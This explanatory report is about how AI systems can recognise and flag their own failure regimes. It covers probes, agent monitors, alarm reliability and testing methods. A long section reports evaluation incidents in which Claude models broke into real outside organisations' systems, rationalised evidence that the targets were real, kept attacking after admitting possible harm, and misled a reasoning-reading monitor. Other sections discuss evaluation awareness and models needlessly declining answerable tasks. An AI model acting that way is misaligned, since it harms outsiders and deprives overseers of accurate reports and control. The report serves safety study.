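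Gnosis came close to its best accuracy after 40% of an answer, although it was trained only on complete answers. This could save a lot of computation on a long proof. However, the length of an answer is unknown until it is finished, so a running system cannot identify the 40% point. Ghasemabadi and Niu did not mark where the errors began, so some of these early predictions may have come after the decisive mistake. They also discarded answers that never reached a valid result, which would exclude most repetition loops.

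### Damaged prompts

Some failures can be predicted before the model generates the first word of its answer. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the prompts of five language models by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. The models often answered correctly anyway. A probe on the first layer's activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether the model would fail.

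Detecting damaged prompts was nearly trivial, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, but predicting failure was harder, with an average AUROC of 0.78. A system may therefore reliably recognize that it is in a known failure regime without being able to predict which inputs in that regime will cause an error.

When the probe flagged the riskiest 10% of inputs, 58% to 77% of the flags were correct, but they covered only 16% to 33% of the failures. Suppose a model fails on 300 of 1,000 damaged prompts and the probe flags 100, of which 70 are real failures. A person who checks only those 100 will miss the other 230 failures. Checking every damaged prompt would catch all 300 but require 700 unnecessary checks.

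The score of 0.78 combines lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the probe may partly be measuring the amount of damage. That would still help sort prompts, but it would be less useful when they are all equally damaged.

### Conversations and agent runs

In a conversation or an agent's run, a warning can come between turns, before the next message or action. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), Baidya, Liang and colleagues asked three language models to read failed runs from five tasks and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Few turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of these usually came late in the run. The table also gives the best accuracy the team's own monitor achieved in predicting failure, regardless of when it raised the alert.

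| Task | Highly relevant turns | Position of the first one | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through | 87% |
| Booking appointments | 5.4% | 84% | 81% |
| Persuading people to donate | 9.0% | 59% | 78% |
| Operating apps | 11.3% | 63% | 79% |
| Household tasks in a text-based world | 9.5% | 69% | 94% |

In a 20-turn customer-support conversation, the first highly relevant turn would come around turn 15. That leaves a person some time to step in, but that turn may itself be the mistake. The models also made their ratings after seeing the whole run, so the ratings don't show how early a monitor could have detected the problem.

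The monitor learns only from whether past runs succeeded. It combines a general estimate of risk, which rises early but is less accurate, with evidence from the few most suspicious turns so far. A second component decides whether to raise an alert now or wait, by balancing accuracy against delay:

α · (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) · (cost of delay)

Suppose a correct prediction scores 1, weighted by α, and the penalty for delay is the share of the run that has passed, weighted by 1 − α. An alert 30% of the way through is right 70% of the time, and one at 80% is right 90% of the time. Waiting for the later alert is better only if α is above about 0.71. An operator can change α without retraining the monitor, for example to get earlier alerts when the model's mistakes would do more harm.

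Asking GPT-5.2 for a risk estimate after each turn cost one to three cents and took three to four seconds. The small monitor cost between 1,103 and 3,749 times less and was 31 to 106 times faster. At its best, it was more accurate than the best large-model monitor on four of the five tasks, though by less than half a percentage point on two of them. But it needs a record of past runs, and Baidya and colleagues say it may need retraining if the agent changes. A new service could start with the large model and switch to the small monitor after collecting enough data.

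### Errors that take a single step

A loop lasts for hundreds or thousands of tokens, but a wrong sign in an equation takes only one. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) marked the onset of such errors by stopping a model at various points in its reasoning, letting it finish several times from each, and counting how often it reached the right answer. If the success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there, they treated the step where this began as the one that ruined the answer.

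They then tested probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A probe trained to predict correctness had an AUROC of 0.81, only slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. At the end of the reasoning, the probe still rated 81% of the larger model's answers that a single step had ruined as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of wrong answers where the model could have recovered throughout.

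The probes were no better at finding the step itself. As with the loops, they added little to a simple rule based on length. These steps tend to come late, and no single probe beat a rule that guessed a late step using only the length of the reasoning. A probe trained specifically for the task on the smaller model lost to this rule in all ten runs, although an average of five probes beat the rule in one of two training setups.

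The results on loops and exam questions extend only partly to subtler failures. Activations can contain a warning before any error is visible, and PREWARN would work for any failure with a marked onset. But a useful warning may not exist for every failure, since the probes gave little warning of loops on Mistral and missed most of the single-step errors.

Some known weaknesses may also take effect too early for a warning during the answer. In the earlier example of the undefined contract term, the model may already have misread the term before it writes a word. A monitor could still stop the answer before anyone sees it, but the developer would do better to check whether the prompt contains the definition.

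## AI agents that met signs of trouble and carried on

An agent can work for hours with nobody watching, so it matters whether it stops to ask when something looks wrong. In ordinary use, it often does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found that Claude checks in more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

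The table shows the most common reasons on each side. Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into these groups, so the shares are approximate.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
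| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of these stops concerned the user's wishes or something Claude needed to continue. Self-flagging would require Claude to stop because it was likely to get the task wrong, which is not among the common reasons. Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or a correction, which suggests that Claude sometimes should have stopped to ask first. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect its behavior.

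As users gain experience, it matters more that the agent stops itself. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users interrupt more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, but they do so after the agent has started to act.

### Tests that reached real systems

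In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis of how the models had behaved.

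All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The instructions also did not list which systems were off limits. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it recognized | How the run ended |
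|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs of the real internet, which its reasoning then explained away | The session timed out during the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | That its target was a real company, which it assumed it was allowed to attack | It lost access to the target |
| Internal research model | Late in the run, that its target was a real company | It stopped by itself |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | That its assigned target had become unreachable | It used up its token budget after failing to abort the task |

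Anthropic is most concerned about the behavior of Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. The most serious impact Anthropic had identified by July came from Opus 4.7, which downloaded and altered a real company's user records.

Anthropic traces the behavior to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is already doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company had already recorded milder forms of both. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords to complete a task.

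Anthropic's developers knew about the tendency, but they had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The failure regime was only partly known, because they did not know that this situation would bring out the tendency's worst form.

In its first explanation, in July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

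### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about the 30th action of a run that lasted almost 1,900. At action 81, it noted in its reasoning that a website's defenses looked like those of the real internet. At the next action, it noted that if the internet was real, the planned upload would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It never systematically tested whether that was true.

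Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the pieces of output from the run one at a time, and they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. A fresh copy might make a better monitor than the model doing the task. It would also need to raise few false alarms in exercises that are simulated, and the 79% figure doesn't measure that.

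Anthropic then paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided on the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost none by the time it published the package. The evidence that the internet was real had grown over the same period, so a developer who waited for more evidence before asking would have been less likely to get a correct answer.

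The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when told its reply would stay private. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7%.

Tools that read the model's activations gave a weak hint that it had doubts it did not write down. Of 234 actions in which the model reasoned that the environment was simulated, 44 showed a signal in the activations that it was real. One of these tools turns activations into written explanations, which can be fabricated, so Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

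### What would have stopped the models

Anthropic next restarted the models from points in the original runs, after editing what they had just seen. It restarted Mythos 5 just before the model committed to the upload, and added technical details typical of a real system. The share of reruns in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

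When the output included a blunt one-line statement that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it.

Reminders quickly became less effective. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to leave alone any system its task had not named. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without the reminder, it never stopped. A warning that only adds text to an agent's instructions may therefore lose its effect within a few steps. Software that pauses the agent until someone responds would not have this problem.

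Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already accepted that the company was real, so adding a record of the company's long history made no difference. When a notice on the target's system prohibited access, the model engaged with the target in 23% of reruns, down from 69%. In nearly all of the remaining cases, it read without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator cut the share of reruns with any engagement to zero.

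When the researchers asked who had authorized an attack on a real company's system, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. Without being asked, it raised the question of authorization in only 1.5% of reruns. It had recognized that the target was real but missed that nobody had given permission. A developer who trained it only to flag real targets would have left out the check for permission, on which its behavior depended.

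### A lucky stop and a broken exit

The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real and decided it was in a complete replica. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that more advanced models respond better.

The reruns weaken that reading. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions gave the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more actions to reach roughly even odds:

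1 − (1 − 0.055)¹² ≈ 0.49

Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, some runs might continue indefinitely.

The same model behaved much better when it had an approved way to give up. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task with a command, without penalty, if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In reruns from the point where the model discovered that its original target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. In reruns from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option therefore worked best before the model had found another path to pursue.

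By contrast, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and recognized that it could not finish, but the abort command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, then carried on and broke into an outsider's system. A working abort command would probably have ended the run hours earlier, but the failed command does not excuse the break-in. The model almost never considered that the system might belong to someone unrelated to the exercise.

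### Recognizing a problem without acting on it

In the four-link chain described at the start of this report, recognition leads directly to a warning, but in these incidents it often did not. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and attacked it anyway. In the edited reruns, Mythos 5 often said that its target might be real and still went ahead.

The earlier example, in which the chain averted 36% of failures, assumed that the system raises a warning whenever it recognizes a problem. Suppose it does so only 7% of the time, the rate at which Mythos 5 stopped or scaled back after conceding possible harm. The chain then averts

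0.36 × 0.07 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5% of failures. Even perfect recognition would raise this only to about 3%.

If a system fails to recognize a failure regime, developers can train it on examples of it, attach a probe, or show the evidence to a fresh copy of the system. If the system recognizes the regime but continues, they instead need to train it to stop, give it a way to stop, or have ordinary code stop it.

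A separate monitor can help with both faults, provided the agent's reasoning does not mislead it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews an agent's actions and reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated claims about a simulation convinced the monitor too. Without access to the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

But the monitor sometimes does better when it can see the reasoning. It caught the internal research model's attack mainly because that model had identified the harm in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases, but it would also raise more false alarms.

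Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. They would also have blocked the exercises, since they trigger on the instructions to break into a computer. Anthropic does not use such filters in these tests because they would flag everything.

### How newer models behaved

To test more models, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. An automated auditor, itself a language model, simulated the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of its runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

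These figures are a large improvement on Mythos 5 but not on the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22%. Anthropic cautions against relying on the exact ranking of the models, but it looks more like Mythos 5 was unusually bad than like models have been steadily improving.

The rates are probably too high as estimates of ordinary behavior, because the auditor actively tries to provoke misconduct. A separate July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives some idea of the difference. AISI deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. AISI counted 19 such actions across 122 runs of several models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The exercises differed,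 so the gap between 21% and 82% does not measure the auditor's effect precisely.

The more serious limitation is that the replication was a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that its surroundings were fake in some way. A model that behaves well in such a test may have better judgment, or it may behave well because it noticed the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation accounts for the newer models' improvement.

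Later models make the question harder to settle. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own audits linked an internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audits do not show whether this awareness made the models' behavior better or worse.

Outside scrutiny is still limited. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Its October review of Anthropic's August risk report is separate and much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on that report, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's account of the incidents.

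### Training a model to accept failure

One Anthropic training method addresses the problem directly. Developers make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. They reward the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. This comes close to training on a known failure regime, because the developers can describe the situation and choose examples of it.

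Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and it produced two candidate models. It trained the first on the tasks. For the second, it left them out and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

The choice shows how commercial pressure can work against handbacks. A user notices every needless question but may never learn about a question the agent should have asked. Because the candidates differed in two ways, comparing them can't show how much each change contributed.

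A later experiment isolates the effect better. Anthropic returned to a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued with a wider range of these tasks. It scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in simulated scenarios:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Continued with more of these tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

The added training reduced biased reasoning. However, a model did the scoring, on only 12 scenarios, and the score measures how the trained model reasons, not whether it stops.

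Anthropic did not find a single cause of the bias. It may arise because many training tasks are simulated, so a model learns to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was fake. The website or application was fake each time, and nothing in those episodes would have taught the model to check.

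### Confessing afterward, and then sooner

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to report their own misconduct. After finishing its answer, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, on anything it did wrong. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, so admitting to a shortcut carries no penalty. The confessions were often accurate even when the model had exploited a flaw in the grading of its main task.

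A confession arrives too late to prevent harm, but it shows that a model can sometimes identify a failure it did not avoid. A 2026 proposal would use this ability as the starting point for earlier warnings. It has five stages:

1. The model reports its failures after it has finished, as in confession training.
2. It corrects them before it ends its turn.
3. It interrupts itself while the failure is under way.
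4. It pauses, asks a question or expresses doubt just before the failure would begin.
5. It avoids the failure without any visible pause.

Each stage supplies training data for the next. For example, a model that can identify where its finished answers went wrong can mark where a later version should interrupt itself. In the third stage, training rewards every correct interruption and gives larger rewards for earlier ones. The developers would track the number of tokens between the start of a failure and the model's first correction, which should fall from stage to stage.

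The proposed first test uses a made-up database of people, cities and books, so that a program can identify every false claim. Its designers would compare an untrained model with versions that had completed one, two or three stages of training, and check whether probes could detect the failure earlier. If the interruptions came earlier but the signal in the activations did not, the model might only have learned typical places to interrupt.

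The proposal is untested. A model might learn to interrupt good answers too, because that is the safest habit under such a reward. There may also be no early signal to learn from. Probes on Mistral, for example, mostly failed to predict repetition loops. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm most readily near the start of its attack and then went ahead, so recognizing trouble earlier would not by itself make such a model stop.

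### Handing a problem to another agent

When agents work in teams, an agent may hand a task back to another agent. The four incidents don't show how well this works, because a single model worked alone in each run. Anthropic says it is adapting its tests to include settings with several agents. One risk to test for is that each agent leaves the checking to the others.

Some invented numbers show how adding agents can reduce the number of checks. Suppose that an agent working alone checks a risky step 60% of the time, but that each member of a team of three does so only 20% of the time. The chance that anyone checks is then

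1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49,

which is lower than for the single agent, although three agents could have checked.

Developers could reduce this risk by naming one agent to receive reports of any problem. An agent that spots a problem would then know where to report it, and the named agent would have no reason to assume that someone else will deal with it.

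## How to test whether a model flags its own failure regimes

An agent that often stops to ask may still stop at the wrong moments, so developers need to test whether the inputs it flags are the ones it would get wrong. The seven steps below draw on separate studies of abstention, early warnings and alarms. No published study appears to have combined all seven.

1. Describe each failure regime clearly enough for outsiders to label inputs with it.
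2. Measure how often the current version of the model fails inside and outside the regime.
3. Pair each input in the regime with a near-copy that the model handles well.
4. Keep some regimes out of training altogether.
5. Fix the false-alarm budget before the test.
6. Compare the lead time of each warning with the time the receiver needs.
7. Score the final outcome with the receiver included.

The running example is a language model that answers questions about contracts. It is in its known failure regime, described earlier, when the contract gives an everyday word a special meaning but the prompt lacks the definition. The receiver is a lawyer who has the full contract.

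### Building the inputs

If the developers label the test inputs themselves, they can decide afterward which ones counted. Two outsiders can instead label the same inputs separately, which also shows whether the description is clear. Their raw agreement can be misleading when a regime is rare. If each of them puts 10% of the inputs in the regime, they will agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, they have achieved

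(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

of the possible improvement over chance, a measure that statisticians call Cohen's kappa. That is rather low, so the developers should sharpen the description. They might state whether a word counts as defined when the contract only gives an example of it.

The developers then run the current model several times on every input, because an update, or the flagging training itself, can make old labels wrong. If the model now handles questions with missing definitions as well as it handles others, the developers should take that regime off the list. Researchers have often skipped this step. Of the three earlier training methods that Yang and colleagues list for comparison, only one came with a partial check of whether the model still solved problems as well as before, and the other two had none.

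Matched pairs of inputs, one inside the failure regime and one outside it, show what the model is reacting to. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) is a useful precedent. It makes language puzzles unsolvable by deleting a single example, so each unsolvable puzzle has a solvable twin that is otherwise identical. Most tests of this kind use unanswerable questions with no such twin. In the contract test, one version would contain the definition and the other would not. The model passes a pair only if it answers the first and flags the second. A model that flags everything passes no pairs, and one that flags half of all inputs at random passes 25%. One that flags 90% of the inputs in the regime and 5% of their twins passes about 0.90 × 0.95 = 86%, if its mistakes are independent.

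Deleting text can leave traces, such as a gap in the clause numbering, and the model might learn to flag those. A third version guards against this by deleting the definition of a word unrelated to the question. The developers should also add the missing definition to a real contract that lacked it and check that the flag disappears.

Held-out regimes test whether the model has learned something more general than the list of known regimes. For example, the developers might train it on missing definitions and test it on missing units of measurement. De Negri and colleagues left two of their seven prompt sources out of training for PREWARN, but the failure was a repetition loop in all seven. The developers need several held-out regimes, because even a thousand questions from one regime show transfer only to that regime. If the model does poorly on them, its flags could still work for the regimes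 on the list, but nobody should expect a warning about a weakness that isn't on it.

### How many flags will be right

Suppose the model fails on 1% of its inputs and flags 90% of those failures, along with 5% of the inputs it gets right. The share of flags that mark a real failure is

r · h / (r · h + (1 − r) · f),

where r is the failure rate, h the share of failures flagged and f the share of successes flagged. The table applies this to 10,000 inputs. Only the failure rate changes from row to row.

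| Failure rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Many tests contain about as many failures as successes, so a developer who looked only at the last row would expect almost every flag to be right. To make half the flags right at a failure rate of 1%, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 5% of successes to 0.9% without missing more failures.

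The problem of false warnings is much older than language models. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds give mostly false warnings when the danger is rare. In practice, thresholds are often loose. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in safety-related workplaces, where designers set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation to miss as little as possible.

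The developers should therefore base the false-alarm budget on the receiver's workload. If the model answers 2,000 questions a day and the lawyer can tolerate 20 unnecessary flags, the budget is about 1% of successes. The developers choose the threshold on separate data, as in PREWARN, and keep it fixed during the test. De Negri and colleagues note that some applications need a limit on missed failures instead, because missing harmful content can do more harm than a false alarm.

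### What false alarms do to people

False alarms can also change how people respond to true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to either all of the alarms or none of them.

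Ignoring alarms can be sensible. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people reacted quickly when most warnings were right and slowly when few were. This was close to the best strategy, given the bonuses and penalties attached to the warnings and to a second task. A lawyer with other work may have equally good reasons to put off checking a flag that is probably wrong, so telling her to be more vigilant may achieve little.

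Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that as the share of correct alarms fell, people less often obeyed alarms without checking and more often compared them with other information. In one of Schuler's own experiments, participants who knew how likely an automated aid was to be right adjusted to it slightly faster. Developers could likewise tell whoever receives a model's flags how likely a flag is to be right, measured at the real failure rate.

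Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied 497 alerts at five US facilities, 47% of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond more slowly to true ones or leave more of them unanswered. Controllers often acted before the alert, which suggests they were watching the traffic themselves. The lawyer has no such independent view if she opens a contract only when the model flags it.

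False alarms can burden even people who handle them well. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports a survey of 26 controllers, in which 73% said that false conflict alerts increased their workload and 38% reported a poorer grasp of the traffic situation. Experts had classified 99.9% of the alerts under review as false.

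Drivers don't always follow the cry-wolf pattern either. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings about road hazards whether or not they were reliable.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed 16 studies to find out how reliable an automated aid must be before it helps. They defined reliability as the share of all cases, including both alarms and silences, that the aid gets right. They scored 35 comparisons by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

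In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies without a proper comparison, added three others, and measured the size of each effect instead of only its significance. They estimated a similar crossover point, 65%, but with a much wider interval, from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid made people do worse, and without those two there would be no crossover point to estimate.

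One of the two appears to be the journal version of an experiment with 32 students reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006). The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while they watched a gauge for failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the others had an aid that was right in 60% of trials. The imperfect aid's errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another.

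Students whose aid gave false alarms were significantly worse at telling real failures from normal readings than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed failures were not significantly worse, although their aid was right equally often. The students with false alarms also tracked the target less well than those with a perfect aid, even when no alarm had sounded, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. The groups were small, however, and *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* found no sign that false alarms did more damage than misses with a baggage-screening aid that was 95% reliable.

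The 70% figure is also a poor pass mark for flagging rare failures. If 1% of 10,000 cases are failures, the contract model correctly flags 90 failures and correctly leaves 9,405 successes unflagged. Its reliability is therefore 95%, even though 495 of its 585 flags are wrong. A model that never flags anything would reach 99%. If correctly unflagged cases don't count, the contract model's figure falls to 90 / (90 + 10 + 495), or 15%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability passed the 65% mark when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it correctly gave no alert, and fell short when they counted none. They found no reliable link between the share of alerts that were right and how much an aid helped, so their data don't provide a better pass mark.

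Later experiments support the idea that poor aids help little. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people with a low-reliability aid were no more accurate than people without one, and a high-reliability aid helped only on difficult tasks. People may keep using a bad aid even when they would do better alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results* recounts that Wickens and Dixon called such an aid a "concrete life preserver". The safest way to set the pass mark is therefore to compare the same receiver directly with and without the flags.

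### Testing with the receiver

For each failure, the developers first record how long before its onset the warning came and whether the receiver needed more time than that to respond. Average times are not enough, because a few slow responses may account for most of the harm, as with drivers. If software can hold the contract model's answer until the lawyer responds, the only harm from a slow response is lost time for her and the client.

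The final score counts the errors that remain after everyone has finished. Without flags, the contract model makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers. Suppose the lawyer gets 95% of the truly difficult questions right, and introduces an error in 1% of the answers that were already correct. If she opens every flag, about 20 errors remain:

10 unflagged + 4.5 she gets wrong + 5 she introduces ≈ 20.

If she opens only 15% of the flags, matching the share that are right, and the model's answer stands whenever she doesn't, about 88 errors remain. The model and its flags are the same in both cases, so a test that measured only the flags would give both the same score.

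The developers should also compare the result with that of random handbacks at the same rate. A skilled receiver improves some answers no matter how the system chooses them, so this comparison shows how much of the improvement comes from the system's choices.

### When the receiver loses practice

A receiver who does well in the first week may do worse after a year. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in.

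Mitchell and colleagues say that people approve an agent's requests one after another until they stop reading closely. Experienced programmers come to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Training could make this worse. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

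Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because users can judge a page after a search engine returns it but have to authorize an agent's actions as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because people rarely study explanations in detail and the explanations can be wrong.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no experiment of its own. Some of its evidence comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. To measure whether receivers adapt or decline, a company can repeat the test with the same people after several months. The repeat test should include some cases without AI help, because a person's results with the system can hold steady while their own skill fades. Good self-flagging might speed up the loss, since the lawyer would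 see only the hardest contracts and get no practice on ordinary ones.

Between full tests, the company can plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, and see whether the receiver catches them. Suppose the lawyer normally catches 90% and the company plants 20 a month. She would catch 15 or fewer by chance only about 4% of the time, so a month like that would be worth investigating. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining when people miss canaries. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. People who fear that may learn to spot the canaries and pay less attention to everything else.

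### Ways to pass without the ability

A model can score well on a poorly designed test by flagging everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. A model that declined all of them would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 44.7%, and an F1 for declining of 0.62, which looks respectable. If only 1% of the prompts were unanswerable, its F1 would be 0.02. The false-alarm budget and the matched pairs each prevent a model from scoring well this way.

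Flagging by topic or wording is harder to spot. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) shows that programs that predict a language model's errors often rely on the question alone. If the model is weak in history, the predictor can flag every history question without distinguishing the ones the model would get wrong. It can also learn to treat yes-or-no questions as safer, because a guess is right half the time.

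Seo and colleagues estimate how much this contributes with a subtraction:

score from the model's own information ≈ full score − score from the question alone.

Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.80, and a version that sees only the question reaches 0.72. The predictor is 0.30 better than guessing, but only 0.08 of that comes from information about the model.

A model can legitimately recognize some known failure regimes from the question alone. A careful reader can notice a missing definition, for example, without knowing anything about the model. The flag is wrong only if the model bases it on something that merely tends to accompany the regime, such as the word "contract". Matched pairs expose this error directly because they keep the topic and most of the wording the same. Developers can also make the opposite edit, keeping the definition missing but changing the contract to a recipe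 or a set of game rules. The flag should remain after this change.

A model may also decline hard tasks that it could have done. AbstentionBench alone can't reveal this because, as *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* notes, it has no separate category for answerable questions that are beyond the model. The model trained in that study also declines such questions. Declining may be right when the model can't solve a problem, but it should answer an equally hard problem that it can solve.

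A model that declines more questions is not necessarily better at choosing which ones to decline. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models before and after adding an example of a declined question to the prompt. After the change, the models together declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered before, and they were not detectably more likely to decline those they had answered worse. Their earlier answers to 76% of these questions had scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

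To measure how often a model declines tasks it could have done, developers can have it attempt every declined task in a setting where mistakes do no harm. If it solves 150 of 200 declined tasks, it declined three quarters of them unnecessarily. Developers should also compare models at equal coverage, meaning that each model attempts the same share of tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### Tests that the model recognizes

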